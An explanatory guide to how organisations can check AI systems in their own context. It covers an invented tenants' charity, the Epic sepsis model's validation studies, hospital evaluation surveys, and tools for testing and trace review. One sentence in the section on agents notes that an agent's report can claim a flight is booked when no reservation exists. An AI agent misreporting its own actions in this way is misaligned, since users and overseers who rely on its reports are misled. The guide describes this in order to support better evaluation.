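# Diagnostic AI tools: how users and teams can check an AI system's performance in their own context

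## What is a diagnostic AI tool?

A diagnostic AI tool gives users of an AI system information they can act on about where and how the system fails in their own work. One example is a set of test questions that staff rerun whenever the supplier updates the system. Another is a program that sorts last month's conversations by type of mistake, and it may well use AI to do so.

The word "diagnostic" came into this field from medicine, through research on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). Researchers there had built many methods for explaining what a model, the trained program that turns an input into an output, does. They tended to claim that these methods let people understand or trust a model. In the early 2020s, some of them proposed a more modest standard and compared such methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray shows a fracture but doesn't help with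 an irregular heartbeat, and no doctor expects it to explain a patient's general health. Similarly, a diagnostic gives people one well-defined insight into a model that they can act on, and those who offer it should first show that it works for a stated purpose.

That definition covers only a model, so it needs to be broadened for people who use AI at work. They use an AI system, which includes the model, its instructions, the documents it can draw on, the software connected to it and the screen the user sees. A system can perform much worse than tests of a single model in it would suggest. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes the PeopleLens, smart glasses that help blind children work out who is around them. Its face-recognition algorithm had shown more than 90% accuracy in earlier tests. When the team combined it with a second model, which locates people in an image,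 the whole system recognised only 10% of the people in a realistic dataset where they did not always face the camera.

The person using the tool is also different. A data scientist who learns that a model is weak on some kind of input can collect better data and retrain it. A user can't do that, but she can check certain answers by hand, replace an outdated document, send the supplier a precise complaint, or stop using the system for one kind of task. Information is actionable for her if it helps her decide whether to do one of these things, and providing such information is harder than it sounds. Beekman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*, gave eight practitioners a toolkit of diagnostic methods and found that they had too little guidance on what the methods revealed and what to do about it. The group was small, but its members worked in the field, and someone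 without that background would presumably get stuck sooner.

### The basic terms, with an invented example

Our example is a tenants' advice charity. The charity and all figures about it are invented. Tenants send it 400 enquiries a month. An AI assistant drafts a reply to each one, and an adviser reads the draft, corrects it and sends it. The advisers know housing law but not AI, and an outside supplier set the assistant up.

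The AI system here consists of a language model (a model that produces text), a page of instructions, a folder of leaflets that the software searches for relevant passages, a link to the charity's mailbox and calendar, and the window in which the adviser edits the draft. Its *context of use* is everything particular to the setting: the tenants, some of whom write in a second language; the advisers, who have little time; the personal data in the emails; the housing rules in force; and what a tenant stands to lose by missing a deadline. A *failure* is any output or action that does not meet the user's goal or the setting's requirements. An accurate summary of the law that leaves out the tenant's deadline is therefore a failure here, though it might suit a student very well. Several failures that share a recognisable condition or cause form a *failure pattern*. For example, the drafts might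 go wrong whenever the tenant is a lodger in the landlord's home.

A *trace* is the full record of one use of the system. For one enquiry, it would contain the tenant's email, the search the software ran, the leaflet passages the search returned, the draft, and the reminder the assistant put in the calendar. The adviser normally sees only the email and the draft.

A *test case* is an input with a statement of what a good result looks like. The statement is the harder part to write. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, suggests checking whether two experts in the subject would independently reach the same verdict on whether an output passes. "The reply should handle lodgers properly" is too vague to meet that standard, but "The reply asks whether the landlord lives in the property before it states a notice period" would probably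 meet it.

The *grader* decides whether an output passes. It can be an adviser, a rule in code that checks for something like the charity's phone number at the end of every reply, or an *AI judge*, which is a language model that judges the draft against the criteria. Anthropic rates code as fast, cheap and repeatable, but prone to reject good answers that take an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. An AI judge can handle free text, but its verdicts can differ from one run to the next, and somebody has to compare them with human verdicts before relying on them.

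Graders make two kinds of mistakes. Suppose that 40 of the month's 400 drafts are wrong, and an AI judge marks 50 drafts as failures, 30 of which are actually wrong. The other 20 are *false alarms*, acceptable drafts that an adviser has to look at again. The 10 wrong drafts that the judge let through are *missed failures*, and a tenant may act on one of them. The charity would have to read all 400 drafts carefully to know these numbers, so in practice it would estimate them by checking a sample.

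### Symptoms and causes

A tenant asks how long she has before she must leave, and the draft gives a period that stopped applying last year. The adviser sees this symptom, which could have several causes. Nobody may have put the new leaflet in the folder. If the leaflet is there, the instructions may require a firm answer every time, even where the leaflet says the answer depends on the type of tenancy. Or the model might be unable to reliably combine two dates and an exception, whatever documents it has. The charity can fix the first problem by uploading the leaflet and the second by rewriting a sentence in the instructions. If the problem is the model's ability, the charity may have to keep such enquiries for its advisers.

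Beekman also draws on the medical distinction between symptoms, which anyone can observe directly, and *signs*, which usually take an instrument or expert knowledge to detect. At the charity, a sign might be an entry in the trace showing that the search returned nothing from the new leaflet. On this account, diagnosis means repeatedly forming a hypothesis and gathering evidence until symptoms and signs together point to a failure pattern.

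An adviser can narrow down the cause without special skills. She pastes the new leaflet into the enquiry and runs it several times, because the replies vary. If the right period now appears every time, the most likely explanation is that the document was missing or the search didn't find it. If the old period still appears, the instructions or the model could still be the cause.

Finding the cause of a problem can take more than a diagnostic tool. The What-If Tool is a program from Google Research for probing models. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) describe a researcher at a large technology company who used it to learn how different input features affected a model that predicted a number. (A feature is one item of information about a case, such as a person's age.) The researcher loaded 2,000 data points, edited values by hand, and then looked at charts of how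 the prediction moved as one feature changed. For one feature that should have mattered a good deal, the line was completely flat on every data point the researcher tried. A search through the code then turned up a bug, unnoticed for some time, that kept the feature from reaching the model in live use.

The tool showed only the flat line. Finding the bug took someone with access to the code, which the charity's advisers don't have. A tool for users could try to name causes or only describe symptoms well, and either design has drawbacks.

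Some evidence suggests that the cause often lies outside the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) covers 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models, and finds the main reliability problems in the surrounding environment, configuration and deployment. But many of these users presumably installed the software themselves, so an organisation that subscribes to a finished assistant may see a different mix of problems.

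### Inspecting a model without code

The What-If Tool was an early attempt to let people examine a model through a visual interface. It needs only the model's inputs and outputs. In one demonstration, two models use census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The user picks a person, raises their capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000, and reruns the prediction. One model's score for a high income rises from 0.336 to 0.991.

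The user can also find the most similar person whom the model placed in the opposite group. In this example, that person had no capital gains, which seems odd because raising the gains had just raised the score. A chart of the prediction across the full range of capital gains explains the result. The model had learned to treat a small gain as evidence of a lower income, a large gain as evidence of a higher income, and no gain as weak evidence either way.

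The tool also compares error rates across *slices* of the data. A slice is a part of the data that shares some feature, such as women, or women of one ethnic group. Comparing slices shows weaknesses that don't appear in the overall error rate.

Wexler and colleagues first intended the What-If Tool for data journalists, activists and civil society groups, but changed their plans after testing it with a variety of people. Users needed a trained model and a dataset, so the audience "ended up being more technical": computer science students, data scientists and product managers. The OECD's *What-if tool* page, part of its catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, still lists lay users among the intended audience, with "absolutely no code required". According to the same page, though, users must provide the address of a model server or install a notebook extension. Users can examine a model without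 writing code, but they still need code for the setup.

*Zeno* (2023) describes a later tool, whose design began with interviews with 18 people who build machine learning products. Twelve of them worked in teams where customer service staff passed on complaints from users. The engineers struggled to reproduce these complaints because most were one-off cases, described only broadly. Diagnostic tools are meant to solve this problem for users, who notice failures but lack the means to report them in a form that anyone can use.

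With Zeno, someone who can program in Python writes short functions that connect the model and define how to score it. Colleagues can then use a web browser to filter the data, save slices, compare versions of the model and set expectations for each slice, such as accuracy above 65% on quiet recordings.

In one of four case studies, a researcher used the tool on a breast cancer detection model that was 80% accurate, but whose developers did not know where it failed. The researcher found that the model did significantly worse on images of denser tissue, as human radiologists also do. Another participant, who had no technical background, was examining an image generator for bias and had always tried prompts one at a time. With the tool, this participant could search a collection of two million prompts and images, and every image that came up for "scientist" showed a man.

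The same participant thought a word like "metadata" would put ordinary users off, but otherwise found the interface usable if someone else sets it up. This is one person's opinion after a one-hour session. None of the four participants used Zeno for long, and all of them worked with early-stage models. The study therefore shows that a non-programmer can find something real with such a tool, but not that an organisation would keep using it.

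### Open-ended text and actions

The What-If Tool handles models that sort cases into classes or predict a number. Each case in the data can include a known answer, so a team can check the model by comparing its output with that answer. A drafted letter has no single correct answer, because ten advisers would write ten different replies to the same tenant, and all ten might be good. A team checking letters therefore has to work out how to grade them, which takes more than simple arithmetic.

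Anthropic describes an example from a public test in which an AI system books flights under an airline's rules. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's earlier models, found a loophole in the rules that gave the customer a better result, but the test as written counted this as a failure. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the user, which would make the verdict a false alarm. An airline might disagree, so whether the output is acceptable depends on whose goals and rules define the context of use.

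Systems also began to act over many steps, by searching, sending messages and changing records. People now call them *agents*. An agent's report can differ from what it did. For example, it may confirm that a flight is booked when the airline's database contains no reservation, and a grader that reads only the message will pass the agent. An early mistake can also affect later steps, so that the visible error appears many steps after its cause.

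*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with an identical input. If an agent gets a task right 75% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. A user who tries something once and likes the result has therefore learned little about what her colleagues will get.

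The evidence therefore comes from the trace, the record of what the system did, rather than from its answer. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) recommends that engineers log an agent's runs and break them into small units, such as single calls to a piece of software, so that recurring failures stand out. Traces are long and messy, so new tools are designed to make them readable. Yan and colleagues built one to help developers compare several runs and find the step where they diverge. The tool in *DiLLS* (2026) summarises the behaviour of several cooperating agents in layers, and 4 of its 12 study participants valued it for showing them kinds of failure they had not considered. Traces are far richer than anything the What-If Tool had to display, but they are also harder for a housing adviser to read unaided.

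### Benchmarks, monitoring, audits and explanations

Several familiar activities resemble and overlap with diagnosis. One is scoring a model on a public benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that anyone can use. A benchmark is useful because it is the same for everybody. *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* recommends benchmarks, where they exist, as the quickest way to start, because results on standard sets often reveal systematic weaknesses. But no benchmark contains the charity's leaflets or its tenants' emails. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, note that benchmarks do not currently measure models inside larger systems and workflows.

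The line between diagnosis and monitoring is less clear. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement of an AI system that is at least partly in use. Their six categories range from whether the system still works as intended to whether it promotes human flourishing. Under this broad definition, a diagnostic tool that checks a live system would count as monitoring. It differs from a developer's monitoring in who receives the result and whose standard applies. For example, the charity's supplier has a dashboard that shows response times, crashes and perhaps a count of complaints, but it has no way of knowing that a fluent, prompt draft contains last year's notice period. The adviser, who has no access to that dashboard, does know the notice period is out of date.

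An independent audit can use the same software as a diagnosis, as the image-generator case with Zeno shows, but its purpose is to give third parties, such as regulators or the public, a judgement they can rely on. The auditor is independent of both the maker and the customer. The charity only needs to know which drafts to check on Monday, not how good the assistant is in general, so its staff can investigate this themselves without being independent.

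An explanation of a single output might highlight the words in a tenant's email that most influenced the draft. Beekman argues that such methods yield signals about individual predictions but don't support the wider investigation, in which people form expectations, gather evidence and look for what recurs. An explanation can be one piece of evidence, but it doesn't show on its own how often a fault occurs.

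### Four ways to find failures

The charity could find its assistant's failures in four ways. The most direct is to write its own tests. An adviser turns thirty awkward enquiries into test cases and runs them whenever the supplier changes something, but these tests cover only the situations she thought of. To find failures in other situations, staff can read traces of past use, note what went wrong, group the notes and count how many fall into each group. This practice, known as *error analysis*, shows what happened and roughly how often, but someone has to read the traces, and staff find the failures only after the replies have been sent.

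A warning during use comes earlier, while the adviser still has the draft open. The tool marks the sentence that states the notice period because no leaflet supports it. This is meant to reduce *overreliance*, which means accepting wrong outputs. But each warning covers only one answer, and if most warnings are false alarms, she may well stop looking at them.

Users can also pool what they notice. A charity that sees a rare failure once a year may take it for a fluke. Twenty charities with the same assistant would see it twenty times a year between them, and could recognize the pattern if they compared notes. When the people who use a system, or are affected by it, lead such an investigation, it is called an *end-user audit*. More people also bring different suspicions about what might be wrong. The researcher who examined the image generator in *Zeno* had previously worked with ordinary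 users of search engines, who often found problems that none of the researchers had thought of.

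## Why are published scores and everyday impressions not enough?

A supplier can usually show a score for its AI system, and anyone who has used the system for a month has an impression of it. Both are evidence, but the score comes from the supplier's test cases, and the impression from whatever the user happened to try and notice. A team's own work may differ from both.

In the tenants' advice charity example, again with invented figures, the supplier tested the assistant on 1,000 housing enquiries. The assistant handled 920 correctly, so the supplier advertises 92% accuracy. Ordinary tenants sent 900 of the enquiries, and the assistant got 860 of those right, or about 96%. The other 100 came from lodgers, who live in their landlord's home, and the assistant got only 60 of those right.

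Now suppose the charity works in a town where lodgers send 280 of its 400 enquiries a month. At the same rates, the assistant gets 168 of the lodgers' enquiries right and about 115 of the other 120. That is about 283 out of 400, or 71%, so the charity gets about 117 wrong drafts a month instead of the 32 it expected.

The supplier's 92% was accurate. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = (share of lodgers × accuracy on lodgers) + (share of others × accuracy on others)

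Lodgers' enquiries made up 10% of the supplier's test set but make up 70% of the charity's enquiries. If the supplier publishes the tool's accuracy for each type of enquiry, the charity can recalculate the average for its own mix in five minutes, which it can't do from a single overall figure.

Even the separate figures might not apply to the charity, because the people writing the enquiries differ too. The supplier may have written its test enquiries in clear, complete English, while the charity's lodgers often write in a second language and leave out the most important fact.

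An average also counts every mistake equally. The team behind the PeopleLens, the smart glasses for blind children, found that some mistakes matter more to users than others. When the glasses failed to identify someone because the child was facing that person's chest, the child fixed the problem by looking up. But users were very confused when the glasses named people who had already left. Microsoft therefore recommends concentrating on those wrong identifications.

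### The Epic sepsis alert

The best-documented case of a published score that did not hold up in practice is that of a sepsis alert used in US hospitals. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague. The alert is part of the patient-record software that Epic Systems supplies to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. A statistical model calculates each patient's risk score every 20 minutes, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets.

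Researchers often rate such a model by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

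In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), they reviewed the records of 27,697 patients who had stayed at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Those patients had 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63.

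The alerts did no better. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at the hospital's chosen threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range. The model set off an alert in 18% of all stays, yet it missed 67% of the septic patients. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Staff would have had to look into about 6,900 alerts to find about 840 septic patients, while about 1,700 other septic patients got no alert.

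Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one health authorities use. It also excluded scores the model produced after a clinician had acted, because clinicians learn nothing new from an alert at that point. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had answered a question that matters less to hospitals and patients.

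Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to catch as many possible cases as it can, and that a higher one would spare ordinary ward staff many needless alerts. This is true, but with a higher threshold the model would also have missed some of the septic patients it caught, who were only about a third of the total. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the AUC, which compares patients' scores and doesn't depend on any threshold.

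Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had written that it identified "only 7%" of septic patients whom a clinician missed. Since 183 is 7% of 2,552, both figures presumably describe the same patients. Whether finding them justifies 6,900 alerts depends on how many staff a hospital has to answer alerts and what else those staff would be doing, which no published score can include.

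Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that organisations need to validate and tune the model before they deploy it, and the company's critics agreed.

A later study of 77,000 adult inpatients at the same hospital, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), shows how much a score can depend on which predictions researchers count. When they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they included only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they included only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected serious infection. The researchers suspect that the model was partly relying on signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis.

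Results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of this first model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

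Epic's warning system may still have helped in some hospitals. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, reports on an independent study by MetroHealth and Case Western Reserve University in which the warning system led to faster antibiotics and better patient outcomes. A hospital that knew only the Michigan result might have switched off a useful tool.

### The revised model

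Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can now retrain the model on their own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Some of these researchers, including Singh, had also worked on the critical 2021 study. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old model, which ran silently on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the developer's claim held up.

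Even so, no hospital could have worked out from Epic's figures how to use the model. To catch 60% of septic patients, the University of Michigan would have had to set its threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more. The model also can't give a reliable score within the first hour and without a blood count, which is when 30% of Michigan's septic patients met the criteria for sepsis. The alert remained a burden at all four health systems, where staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. All four had retrained the model on local data beforehand, so the results don't show how well it works without retraining.

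Before deciding whether to use the new version, the Mass General Brigham hospitals ran it for five and a half months without showing clinicians its scores. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compares those scores with what happened in 198,494 encounters, using three official definitions of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, 5,832 encounters involved sepsis and the AUC was 0.89. Under the definition hospitals use for quality reporting to Medicare, 2,366 did and the AUC was 0.94. Under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition, the AUC was 0.85.

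This test also gives a real example like that of the charity's lodgers. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, again as defined by Sepsis-3, the AUC was 0.84 overall, but 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care. An intensive care team that relied on the overall figure would overestimate how well the system works for its patients.

A silent run doesn't require special skill in statistics if the numbers are small. The charity could let its assistant draft replies for two weeks while the advisers keep writing their own, then compare the two.

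### How many hospitals check for themselves

Many hospitals do some checking, though it's hard to know how much. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey funded by the US government. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 71% said they had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. For bias, the share rose from 44% to 57%. About half of the hospitals surveyed responded, one person answered for each, and 15% of the answers on accuracy were "don't know". The percentages also don't show how thorough the evaluations were.

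A study in *Health Affairs* found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked them for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that used models to automate billing were less likely to check than those that used them to predict risks for inpatients. The researchers suspected that hospitals wrongly regard administrative uses as less risky. Billing was also the fastest-growing use in Chang and colleagues' data, up from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI in one year.

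These figures cover models that predict a number or sort patients into classes. Hospitals have since taken up systems that write text. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 77% of US hospitals used such systems in 2025, most often to turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. They give no figure for local checks. A clinical note can't be scored with an AUC, so checking one is presumably more work than checking a prediction.

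Official guidance now asks for local checks but leaves the details open. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) jointly recommended "appropriate local validation", which CHAI says each organisation should interpret to suit its own context. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* lists more concrete steps: a hospital should ask a vendor how it validated the product and whether it can also do so locally, monitor risky uses more closely, and decide who is responsible for monitoring. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification that covers monitoring and validation, among other areas. HIT Consultant (2026) notes that it is voluntary.

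The flexibility is practical because a strict rule might keep small hospitals from using AI at all. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models, according to the University of Minnesota, where the *Health Affairs* study's lead author works. But a loose rule leaves patients at small hospitals with the least-tested systems.

### Why personal experience misleads

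A team without data scientists might prefer to rely on its own experience, which comes from its own cases, but that experience can mislead. People have to generalise from the answers they have seen, and they do this as if the system were a person. An adviser who sees a colleague resolve a difficult case about inheriting a tenancy can safely assume that he also knows how to calculate a notice period. A language model may resolve the difficult case and still get the notice period wrong.

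Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied such inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They collected 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks from two public benchmarks, of people seeing what a language model got right or wrong and then judging where else it might succeed. People generalised consistently enough that the researchers could train a program to predict their judgements, but the models' successes and failures often followed a different pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could therefore do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

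A better model can leave its users worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a correct draft saves an adviser 10 minutes and a wrong one takes 200 minutes to repair. Using the assistant saves time only if it is right more than about 95% of the time, because 95 correct drafts save 950 minutes, roughly what 5 wrong ones lose. A weak model makes obvious mistakes on the first day, so nobody uses it for these drafts and no time is lost. A strong model answers several hard questions very well, and the adviser concludes that it must be right 98% of the time on easier ones. If the true rate on those is 85%, then 100 drafts save 850 minutes and lose 3,000.

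Suppliers have since replaced the models in that study, so nobody should apply its results to current systems without a new test. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but this also gives users more reason to trust them on the tasks where they still fail.

People also generalise too readily from a single output. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people refining their instructions to a model stopped as soon as it did what they wanted once, or gave up on promising instructions after a single failure. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models, and these researchers knew that one output is not enough to judge a model by. One had recruited her husband and a student to run the same prompts hundreds of times by hand to catch rare behaviour. But most participants found it overwhelming to read many outputs side by side.

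Some failures show up only across several outputs. When Reif and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for a short biography of a made-up historical figure, most of the characters were called Elara. Each biography might be good on its own, so only someone who read several would notice the repetition. This would matter to a teacher using the model to write thirty different exercises.

Luck can also hide a weakness. At a charity where one enquiry in ten comes from a lodger, an adviser's first 20 drafts would include about two for lodgers. If the assistant gets 60% of drafts for lodgers right, there is a 36% chance that both are right.

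A failure also affects her opinion only if she recognises it. She notices a clumsy sentence at once, but she can mistake a fluent error for a success and count it in the assistant's favour. This is one reason users can be highly satisfied with a system that fails at their tasks. They can't rely on the system's own statements about how sure it is to spot these errors.

### When a published score is enough

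Not every team needs to test everything. Some of the researchers Reif and colleagues interviewed were content with less. One used standard benchmarks because they measure general accuracy, which the researcher wanted to improve in a model. Another tried an automatic metric a few times, found that it "seemed OK", and didn't look closely.

For many routine tasks, it's sensible to rely on published scores and everyday impressions. If the charity uses its assistant to shorten a newsletter or make an email more polite, thousands of other people use the same model for nearly the same thing, so their results are likely to carry over. The adviser reads the whole text before sending it and can see whether it's polite. A mistake takes her a minute to fix. If writing and marking 50 test cases takes ten minutes each, the charity would spend more than eight hours on a test that could save it very little.

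A local check is more important when users can't see a failure in the output, when a failure has serious consequences, or when the team's cases are unusual. The lodgers' notice periods meet all three conditions. Hospital billing may meet the first two, although it looks like routine office work.

Even a small check can be useful. If the charity picks 20 lodger drafts at random and finds 12 right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 39% and 78%. That range is too wide to choose between two similar suppliers, but it's enough to show the advisers that the advertised 92% doesn't apply to their lodgers.

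## How can people test an AI system on their own tasks without writing code?

To learn whether next month's version of the assistant is better, the charity's advisers need a test they can repeat with the same tasks and the same written standard, not just a single check of 20 drafts. They can run this test without writing code, and they know better than the supplier what a good reply contains.

### Building and running a test

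The charity starts by taking 40 real enquiries from its mailbox. It removes names and addresses but keeps the tenants' wording, including spelling mistakes. If it draws 30 of the enquiries at random, the share of good drafts among those 30 is a fair but rough estimate for an ordinary month. The other 10 may be the hardest enquiries an adviser remembers. She will probably find more failures among these, but that result applies only to hard enquiries, so the charity should count the two groups separately. Traces are another source of tasks, and Anthropic offers a plugin that builds tests from them.

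Next, the advisers write down what a good result looks like for each task. For a lodger who has been told to leave by Friday, they might require that the reply mentions Friday and that any notice period it gives appears in a leaflet. It helps to separate what a reply must contain from what would improve it. Otherwise, leaving out a phone number counts as much as leaving out the deadline. The first few standards will probably need revising, because people often notice what they want only when they see a draft that lacks it.

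The assistant then drafts a reply to each enquiry several times, since its drafts vary. Each run should start in a new conversation, or text from one task may influence the next. The charity also has to decide in advance what counts as a pass. It might require five good drafts out of five when a tenant faces a deadline, but only four for a question about opening hours.

Running 40 tasks five times produces 200 drafts. At two minutes each, an adviser would need nearly seven hours to grade them. This is why most tools offer an AI judge, though someone has to check its grades before relying on them. The grader should also stay the same from one round to the next. If a strict adviser grades the old version and a lenient one grades the new, the assistant will seem to have improved.

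A pass rate is easier to interpret next to a baseline, which is whatever the charity would use instead, such as the old version, a rival product, or the advisers' own replies. This comparison should be blind. A colleague deletes anything that reveals the source of the two replies and puts them side by side in random order, and the adviser picks the better one. If she knew which was which, her hopes for the new version could influence her choice in close cases.

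The charity repeats the whole test after every update. A supplier can replace the model behind a product without changing anything the user sees, so it's worth rerunning the test about once a month, even without an announced update.

### Tools that run the test

Anthropic's skill-creator does much of this work for *skills*, which are written instructions that tell Claude how to do a particular job, such as reviewing a confidentiality agreement against a company's own criteria. According to Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator*, most people who write skills are experts in their subject, not engineers, so in 2026 the company added tests that they can set up in plain language. The user writes test requests, attaches files if necessary and describes what a good result looks like. The tool then runs the requests and reports which passed.

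It starts a separate copy of the system for each test, so nothing carries over between tests. It can also run a blind comparison, in which an AI judge sees two outputs without knowing which version of the skill produced which. One of the outputs can come from Claude without the skill, as a baseline. If Claude passes the tests that way, the skill's instructions may no longer be necessary. This applies mainly to skills that teach Claude something it couldn't do well. A skill that describes a team's own procedure stays useful for longer, and the test checks whether Claude still follows the procedure.

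Anthropic reports that its skill for PDF documents had trouble with forms that have no fillable fields, where Claude must place text at exact coordinates. Tests isolated this failure, and the company fixed it by tying positions to the coordinates of text already on the page. The tool also checks whether Claude uses a skill at the right moments. After Anthropic ran this check on six of its public skills, Claude used five of them more reliably.

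All these results come from the company itself. It doesn't report how many test requests the five improvements were based on, or how well subject experts could use the tool without its help. The judge is presumably also a Claude model and may share blind spots with the system it judges. The charity could use skill-creator directly only if its assistant ran on Claude with skills.

Weval is a free platform that covers more models but less of the system. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives the example of a doctor in Mumbai with a healthy, well-nourished patient who has joint pain. A chatbot attributes the pain to malnutrition and poor sanitation, and overlooks the autoimmune diseases common among women of the patient's age. On Weval, the doctor could describe such cases and the criteria for a good answer. The platform would then test the most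 popular language models on these cases and add the results to a public library, where other doctors could find them.

The doctor is a made-up example, and the Collective Intelligence Project gives no results from real users. Weval tests models without the charity's leaflets and instructions, so it could help the charity choose a model but wouldn't show that a leaflet was outdated.

Both tools are simplest to use when one request leads to one answer, but many people work in longer exchanges. They might ask for a chart of sales by region and then add "only last year". *Lexara* (2026) describes a toolkit for testing chatbots that make charts through such exchanges. Its test cases come from real conversations of several turns and are labelled by the difficulty they pose, such as an ambiguous request or one that depends on an earlier turn. Its measures allow for partly correct charts and for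 several acceptable answers. A low-code interface lets people compare models and instructions turn by turn. The charity could likewise include a few enquiries in which the tenant writes back with a correction.

### Testing by feel

Most people who test AI systems themselves do so informally. They try a few things from their own work and form an opinion, a practice many now call *vibe-testing*. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this and then tried to automate it.

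They first surveyed 51 volunteers found through social media. About 47% were AI experts, another 47% had other technical backgrounds, and only 6% were non-technical. 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had come across one that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The volunteers most often tried tasks from their own work and compared answers side by side. When asked how they judged answers, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity, and 41% how well the answer fitted into their work. These figures describe enthusiasts, and a survey of housing advisers might give quite different results.

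The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. They used language models to find each passage in which a reviewer tried something specific and gave an opinion, then checked the passages by hand. They chose the 40 for variety, so the collection shows what kinds of tests people run but not how common each kind is. People varied what they asked, for instance how much they left unsaid and how strict a format they demanded. They also varied how they judged the answer, for instance by its tone or how tiring it was to read.

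Itzhak and colleagues built a pipeline with three stages. A language model first turns a short description of a user into a profile of what the user asks for and values. It then rewrites benchmark tasks as that user might phrase them. Finally, AI judges compare two models' answers from the user's point of view. An answer that passes the benchmark's correctness tests beats one that fails. If both pass or both fail, the winner is chosen by the judges' preferences, weighted by what matters to that user.

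The researchers tried this on 100 short Python programming tasks from one benchmark, and on another 100 from a second. The users were four invented characters, from a statistics student who needs everything explained to an experienced developer who wants concise code. As a control, the researchers also reworded each task neutrally, without adding anything about the user. If any rewording had changed the winner, the control would have shown it. This table gives the share of comparisons on the first benchmark that GPT-5.1 won against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same company:

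| Simulated user | Original task | Neutral rewording | Personalised task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

For the beginner and the intermediate learner, the preferred model changed when the task was reworded to sound like something they would write, while neutral rewording made almost no difference. Both preferences also reversed when GPT-5.1 was compared with the older GPT-4o. The shifts were much smaller between two Qwen models, and the beginner's result stayed at 54%.

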